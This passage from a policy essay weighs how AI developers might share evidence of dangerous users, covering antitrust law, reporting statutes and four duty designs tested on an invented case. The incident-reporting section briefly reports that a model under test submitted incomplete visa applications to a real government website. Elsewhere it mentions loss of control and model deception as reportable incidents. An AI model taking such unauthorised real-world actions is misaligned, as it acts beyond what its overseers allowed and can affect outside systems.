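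An agreement among developers to ban a user would be riskier, because antitrust law can treat a joint refusal to deal as a boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. Developers that jointly cut off resellers suspected of helping Chinese companies copy their models might be in a similar position.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that companies' lawyers are too unsure of antitrust law to let researchers directly contact their peers at other companies. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and official advice on a particular plan can take months. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and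 had not discussed how to counter it.

This account comes from people whose institute helped with a bill to change the law, and companies can also use caution about antitrust as an excuse for not helping a rival. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. That seems right for simple warnings about attacks.

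Official guidance could quickly reassure developers' lawyers about antitrust. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. But guidance does not stop customers or states from suing, which is one reason Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity law. US guidance also has no force in Europe, where competition law separately restricts information exchanges between competitors.

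### A proposed antitrust exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July, would give AI companies similar protection. They could exchange information in good faith about six kinds of risk, including distillation by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. A company that was sued would have to prove that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the exchange had another purpose. Recipients would need internal controls on how their staff used the information. The protection would not cover boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

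The U.S. Senate bill would help Anthropic warn OpenAI about Alibaba's accounts, but it would probably not cover Pickering's fraud or the threats of violence in a case like Tumbler Ridge. Unlike the 2015 cybersecurity law, it sets aside only antitrust law and leaves privacy law unchanged. A company could use it to defeat a rival's antitrust claim and still lose to a user who sues under the Stored Communications Act.

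The most disputed part would let companies agree to delay releasing or developing models after notifying the Justice Department. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies have sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration sees as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of already making an illegal agreement to slow down.

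An agreement to withhold products restricts competition directly, while a warning about a jailbreak hardly affects it. Congress could pass the bill's protection for exchanging information without the part on delays. A duty to share would need less antitrust protection than a voluntary exchange, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement. They would still need to know where the duty ended, because anything they shared beyond it would be voluntary.

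### Where current laws and bills send information

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines to the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal reporting duty. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes who would receive reports under the bill's July version, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, gives the deadline.

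| Law or bill | Status | Who receives reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties in force since August 2025 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
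| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | A Commerce Department official and state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours |

None of these sends logs to rival developers, and they cover little of the misuse that a sharing duty is supposed to catch. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), loss of control over a model, certain kinds of deception by a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses similar thresholds. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed or injured about 30 people besides the attacker, so it would have fallen below the 50-casualty threshold even if it had been directly linked to a chatbot.

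*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that would give the government more power: a revised FRONTIER Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies. The comparison mentions no duty to give logs to competitors. Unlike the July version of FRONTIER, none of the three would override stronger state laws, so developers might have to report the same incident to several authorities.

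*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the government in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Those reports would also go to federal officials.

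The Frontier Model Forum defends keeping incident reporting separate from information sharing. In its view, a company reports an incident to an authority after something has gone wrong, whereas information sharing runs in many directions and can cover near misses and early suspicions. But an authority can also pass on what it learns. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year, which is far too slow for a new jailbreak. Lawmakers could instead require the office to send other developers a technical description within days, without names or conversations. That would avoid most of the privacy and antitrust problems of a direct exchange, but it would cover only incidents serious enough to report.

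## Testing four forms of duty on one worked case

Most incident reports reach an authority after the harm has happened. A sharing duty should help earlier, while several companies each hold part of the evidence and someone still has time to act.

Lawmakers could choose among four designs. Under a voluntary exchange with a liability shield, developers could warn each other without being sued for it. A signal duty would require a developer to send the others a signal whenever its reviewers confirmed severe misuse, and require the others to check the signals they received. A question duty would let developers keep their logs but require them to answer a clearinghouse's questions about them. A bulk duty would give every developer its rivals' logs.

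A country could adopt more than one of these duties. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that Congress could make sharing under that Act compulsory for some companies, such as cybersecurity firms or cloud providers. In 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring certain organisations to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government, and left the voluntary exchange in place.

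### One man and three chatbots

Rob Pickering's fraud might not count as severe misuse, so this test uses a more dangerous invented user, Neil Garvey. He wants to attack his former colleagues at a furniture warehouse. He has accounts with three developers, A, B and C, all under the same phone number.

On day 1 he tells A's chatbot that the people who sacked him will regret it. A's classifier flags the conversation, and on day 3 a reviewer reads it and bans him. He has given no date and described no plan, so A does not call the police. On day 8 he asks B's chatbot when the warehouse holds its summer party and how many people usually come. The party is on day 30. On day 15 he asks C's chatbot to help with a letter saying goodbye to his sister and asking her to take his dog, and the chatbot gives him the number of a crisis line.

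B sees a question about a party, and C sees a man who may be suicidal. Only someone who knew about all three conversations would see that one man has a grudge, a place and a date, and does not expect to survive.

### If sharing is voluntary

A's reviewer may send a signal on day 4, with a hash of Garvey's phone number and the line "threats against former workplace, confirmed by a person". B and C look him up and find nothing of interest, because he has not yet asked about the party or written the letter. If B keeps watching the account, it notices the party question on day 8 and tells A. C tells them about the letter on day 15, and one of the three calls the police with two weeks to spare.

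Any of them may also do nothing. A's team may be busy, B may look once and close the file, and C may not belong to the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage sharing. A shield would provide them, but it would not give anyone the time or motive to share.

US banks offer a rough idea of how many companies use such a permission. According to FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes agency, more than 6,100 institutions had registered to discuss suspects with each other under section 314(b) in the 2024 fiscal year. Only 1,693 of them mentioned the scheme in a suspicious activity report, and those reports made up about 1% of the 4.7 million that FinCEN received. Others may have exchanged information and found nothing to report, or filed reports without mentioning where a tip came from.

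### If developers must send signals

A signal duty would require A to send the signal, which goes out on day 4. B and C must by law check it on arrival and keep it on a watch list for a set period. On day 8, B's software alerts a reviewer that a listed user has mentioned a warehouse. Because the reviewer knows about the threat, the party question looks very different, and B can call the police on day 9. C's letter would strengthen the case on day 15, but nobody has to wait for it.

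Other developers learn nothing about Garvey beyond the description and a hash that matches none of their customers. But the duty starts only when a reviewer confirms severe misuse. If A's reviewer had decided that Garvey was only venting, B and C would have received nothing.

Under the existing US duty to report child sexual abuse material, OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 15,079 for the same period, 84% of which came from software that recognised known images. Only 193 of Anthropic's reports concerned grooming, trafficking, an imminent risk to a child or similar behaviour. Garvey's threat is more like those 193, because someone has to read the conversation and judge what he means.

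### If developers must answer questions

A question duty resembles a second scheme for banks, described in FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions ("314(a)")*. An investigator who suspects someone of terrorism or significant money laundering sends the name to FinCEN, which posts it for banks nationwide. The banks search accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six. They have two weeks to report any match and do not reply if they find none. A match is only a lead, so the investigator still needs a subpoena or something similar to see documents. By September 2025 the scheme had handled 8,125 requests, 886 of them about terrorism, according to FinCEN (2025), which gives no figure for crimes solved.

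The banks' timetable would be too slow in Garvey's case. FinCEN posts names every two weeks. If A reported him to a clearinghouse on day 4, just after one posting, the next posting would come on day 18 and the answers would be due on day 32, two days after the party.

A faster timetable can fail too. Suppose the clearinghouse asks on day 5 and wants answers within 48 hours. On day 7 B truthfully answers that Garvey has an account and has asked about nothing but recipes. He asks about the party the next day. B therefore has to be required to update its answer if something changes over the following weeks. The clearinghouse would then learn about the party on day 8 and the letter on day 15, and it could call the police without telling B or C what the other had found.

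The duty to answer also depends on someone prompting the first question. It does not oblige A to report Garvey, and a clearinghouse that has never heard of him would not know to ask about him. The clearinghouse could send out a general question about threats to workplaces, as the FDA does about drugs with its Sentinel system, but the answers would include many employees who are merely angry.

### If rivals get the logs

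A bulk duty would eventually give A, B and C all three conversations. If lawmakers copied the seven-day delay in the European order on Google's search data, the party question would reach A and C on day 15, and the letter would reach A and B on day 22. A, B or C could then work out the plan with more than a week left.

They could do so only if they could tell from the logs that the three conversations came from one man. If the developers had removed the phone number and every other identifier to protect users, A would receive two conversations that seemed to come from strangers, among many millions of others. If they left the phone number in, every rival could learn that Garvey is about to give his dog to his sister, and could read everything other users had told a chatbot that month.

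Police and litigants would also have more developers to ask for users' conversations. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the contents of users' data in the first half of 2026. If 20 developers held copies of the same conversations, an official who met resistance from one could try another.

### How many accusations would be right

Garvey is easy to recognise because the reader knows what he is planning. Without that knowledge, reviewers would have to find people like him among a vast number of harmless users.

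Suppose the developers have 100 million users in total, 100 of whom are dangerous. Their classifiers catch 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, producing 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones, which leaves 81 dangerous users and about 500 innocent ones. Only about one in seven of the remaining flags is correct. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes nearly 17,000 hours.

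In general, if N is the number of users and D the number of dangerous ones,

share of accusations that are right = Dck ÷ (Dck + (N − D)fm).

Here c is the share of dangerous users that the classifiers catch, and k is the share of those caught users that reviewers keep. For innocent users, f is the share that the classifiers flag, and m is the share of those flagged users that reviewers keep. The table changes one assumption at a time.

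| Change | Dangerous users accused | Innocent users accused | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| Classifiers catch 99% of dangerous users | 89 | 500 | 15% |
| Classifiers wrongly flag 0.01% | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Reviewers keep 2% of false flags | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Only 10 users are dangerous | 8 | 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 users are dangerous | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| A second reviewer keeps 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones | 73 | 50 | 59% |

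A classifier that catches more dangerous users hardly helps, because nearly all the errors are innocent people wrongly flagged. Adding a second reviewer helps a lot, because it clears 450 innocent people and misses eight true cases, as long as the second reviewer doesn't simply repeat the first one's mistakes.

Real companies also use several stages. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess what its software flags, a small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation, and the company tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others. OpenAI made over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). If ChatGPT has roughly a billion users, that is about 80 a year for every 100 million. The assumption of 100 dangerous users is therefore not absurd,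 although OpenAI has not said how many of those referrals led to an arrest or were mistaken.

### What a second company's evidence adds

The best argument for sharing is that it can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. Suppose 30 of the 81 dangerous users left important evidence with another developer, and that matching phone or payment hashes links the accounts 80% of the time. That produces 24 dangerous users with evidence from two companies. If 1% of the 500 innocent users did something equally suspicious elsewhere, the same matching rate adds four innocent users. About six in seven of these 28 users are dangerous, compared with one in seven of those under suspicion before sharing.

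The improvement depends heavily on the 1% figure. People who have lost a job do ask about the summer party, sometimes because their friends still work there. If 10% of the innocent users had done something that looked equally bad, there would be 40 of them alongside the 24, and most of the accusations would again be wrong.

The lack of a match does little to show that a user is safe. The roughly 553 users without a match include 57 dangerous people, about one in ten. A developer could not safely ignore these 553 users, but it would have no good reason to report all of them to the police.

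### Comparing the designs

The comparison below uses the same invented figures and 20 developers. Under the voluntary exchange, companies share half of their confirmed cases and recipients follow up half of what they get. Under the question duty, companies also volunteer half of their cases to the clearinghouse, but the other companies have to answer. A case counts as found when someone has the evidence from both companies. Reviewers or classifiers missed 19 dangerous users, about seven of whom should also have left evidence elsewhere, so the table treats the bulk duty more generously and assumes that pooled logs reveal 80% of all 37.

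| | Voluntary exchange | Signal duty | Question duty | Bulk duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 6 | 24 | 12 | 30 |
| Innocent people exposed outside their own developer | 250 | 500 | 250, mainly to the clearinghouse | About 100 million |
| Extra copies of a new attack prompt | 0 to 19 | None, if signals leave out the wording | 1, at the clearinghouse | 19 |
| Commercial gain to rivals | Slight | Slight | Almost none | Large |
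| Cost | Low | Moderate | Moderate, plus the clearinghouse | Very high |
| Main legal difficulty | Antitrust and privacy lawsuits; weak basis in Europe | European rules on accusations of crime | A duty to search may turn US developers into government agents | Probably disproportionate in Europe; trade-secret claims in the US |

The bulk duty finds six more cases than the signal duty but exposes 200,000 times as many innocent people. Even the figure of 30 is optimistic. If three developers each ran their own classifier over everyone's logs and made unrelated mistakes, they would wrongly flag about 300,000 people instead of 100,000. After review, about 1,500 innocent users would still be flagged, and about one accusation in 18 would be correct.

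The banks' experience gives some idea of what questions cost. FinCEN puts the cost of its scheme at about $67 million a year for 12,726 institutions, or $5,300 each, plus $1.1 million for the government's own staff. But that is based on an average search time of four minutes per name, and in 2022 FinCEN estimated 32 minutes. Banks still complain about false matches when a request gives too few details. B could look up a phone hash in seconds, but deciding whether Garvey has said anything relevant would take a person much longer.

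### What would change the ranking

The signal duty finds more cases than the voluntary exchange only because of the assumption that companies would otherwise share and check half the time. If they always did both, the voluntary exchange would also find 24 cases, and the duty would add nothing. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum may almost always share and check when the threat involves biological weapons, but do so far less consistently when it involves a man with a grudge against a warehouse.

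Developers would also find 24 cases under the question duty if the law made them report confirmed severe misuse to the clearinghouse. This duty would then expose fewer people than the signal duty, because a developer with no matching account would not need to hear about the accusation. Private set intersection could do the matching. But the question duty would add a step, and therefore some delay, to every case.

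The strongest argument for sharing bulk logs is that they could help catch offenders who hide their identity. If Garvey and others like him used a different phone and card for each account, hashes might match only 20% of the time, and developers would find six cases under the signal duty. Software that compared the writing in pooled logs might still connect half of the 37, or about 18. But it would have to recognise people by their writing and private circumstances, which anonymisation tries to prevent, so a bulk duty cannot offer both this benefit and good privacy.

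Someone could also argue that finding six extra cases is worth almost any drawback if one of them is a person about to release a virus. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons but much weaker for most other misuse. A lower threshold for signals about biology would catch some of those cases without sending users' everyday conversations to 19 companies.

Every design could also fail if either of two other assumptions is wrong. If only three of the 81 dangerous users had left evidence elsewhere, the signal duty would find about two of them while exposing 500 innocent people. And if developers monitored less because they relied on each other's findings, and their classifiers caught 60% of dangerous users instead of 90%, reviewers would confirm 54 cases instead of 81. The signal duty would then find 16 cases with evidence from two companies, ten more than the voluntary exchange finds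 with full monitoring, but 27 more dangerous users would go undetected.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

Each form of duty can fail even when the official totals look good, so the law should specify in advance which figures developers must publish or show to an auditor.

| What goes wrong | Where it is most likely | Figure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies join but do not share | Voluntary exchange | Share of members that sent a signal someone used |
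| Recipients ignore what they get | Voluntary exchange, signal duty | Share of signals that nobody checked |
| Innocent people lose their accounts | Signal duty | Successful appeals, and errors in a random sample |
| Developers look less hard for misuse | Signal duty, question duty | Share of planted test conversations that they catch |
| Answers come too late | Question duty | Hours between a question and its answer |
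| Questions spread to lesser offences | Question duty | Share of questions outside the listed harms |
| Rivals train on the conversations | Bulk duty | Planted facts that a rival's model repeats |
| Someone leaks or steals the data | Bulk duty, any clearinghouse | Planted records that turn up elsewhere |

A single total can hide most of this, as Lantern's rising count of signals did. The Record reported that sharing through the US government's exchange of cyber threat indicators fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One company's contributions then pushed the total back up. An auditor should therefore look at each member separately.

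Appeals are hard to interpret on their own. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, and about 4% of the 36,000 appeals succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, and 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals (nearly 11%) succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its staff may have become more willing to admit them. Many of the bans are also unrelated to dangerous requests, such as those for using Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Only about 3.5% of banned users appealed in either period, so these figures are weak evidence about the rest.

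OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or the referrals by country, and that it will decide which findings are meaningful. A law would have to be more specific about what must be reported.

### Thresholds and deletion dates

Anthropic's figures show why a signal duty needs a high threshold. If the duty had covered every ban, Anthropic alone would have sent 11.4 million signals in six months, including at least 42,000 accusations it later withdrew.

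The law could instead list a few severe harms, such as planned killings and biological weapons, and require two reviewers to agree before a signal goes out. It should also require B to have evidence of its own before it closes Garvey's account, and stronger evidence before it calls the police.

Signals have to be kept long enough for the next piece of evidence to arrive. A watch list that deleted Garvey's signal after seven days, on day 11, would catch the party question but miss the letter to his sister. A longer period keeps more innocent people under suspicion. If the 500 false accusations arrive evenly over a year, about ten of those people are on the list at any time with a seven-day limit, about 120 with a 90-day limit and all 500 with a one-year limit. Ninety days looks like a reasonable start for signals that match nobody. Lawmakers should put the limit in the statute, because two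 organisations that commented on FinCEN's scheme last year were still asking FinCEN to set or clarify how long banks may keep the names.

### Appeals and audits

An accused user can answer the accusation only if someone has kept the evidence. Rijo describes a case in which OpenAI gave the FBI information about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show that the farmer was writing fiction, or that he ignored repeated warnings.

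So the developer that sends a signal should keep the whole conversation, including the model's replies, until the appeal period ends, even though recipients delete the signal earlier. An independent panel could read the conversation at the developer. If Garvey won his appeal, every recipient would have to confirm that it had lifted any restriction based on the signal.

If one accusation in seven is right, an auditor's random sample of 100 accusations should contain about 14 correct ones, and usually between 7 and 21. That sample is large enough to detect a fall to one in 50, but not to distinguish one in seven from one in eight.

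Developers miss only 19 cases among 100 million users, so an auditor who read the chats of a million randomly chosen users would probably find none of them. Planting test conversations would work better. If an auditor posed as dangerous users in 200 conversations with a developer's chatbot, a system that catches 90% should flag about 180. If it flagged only 150, that would be strong evidence that the system had deteriorated. Only the auditor should know which accounts are fake until the developer has reviewed them, and a rule must stop reviewers from reporting an invented attacker to the police.

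### When the law should expire

Nobody knows how often people like Garvey split their plans between companies, so the first version of any duty will rest on guesses. An expiry date would force lawmakers to review the figures. The Congressional Research Service says a short extension of the 2015 Act would let Congress see how it works alongside newer laws, while a long one would give companies more certainty.

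The Act's lapses and short extensions also show how an expiry date can backfire. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that industry groups now want to attach a renewal through 2035 to the annual defence bill. According to Roll Call, one Senate renewal bill would have applied the Act's protection retroactively to cover a lapse. A law on AI developers could avoid that problem by permanently protecting whatever companies properly shared while it was in force.

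Four years would probably be long enough to collect useful figures, and an independent review published after three years would keep renewal from depending on a last-minute vote. The statute could also name the results that would justify renewal, such as how often a second company's evidence changed a decision and what share of those accusations proved right. Without renewal, the duty to send signals would end and recipients would delete what they held, but developers could still warn each other voluntarily.
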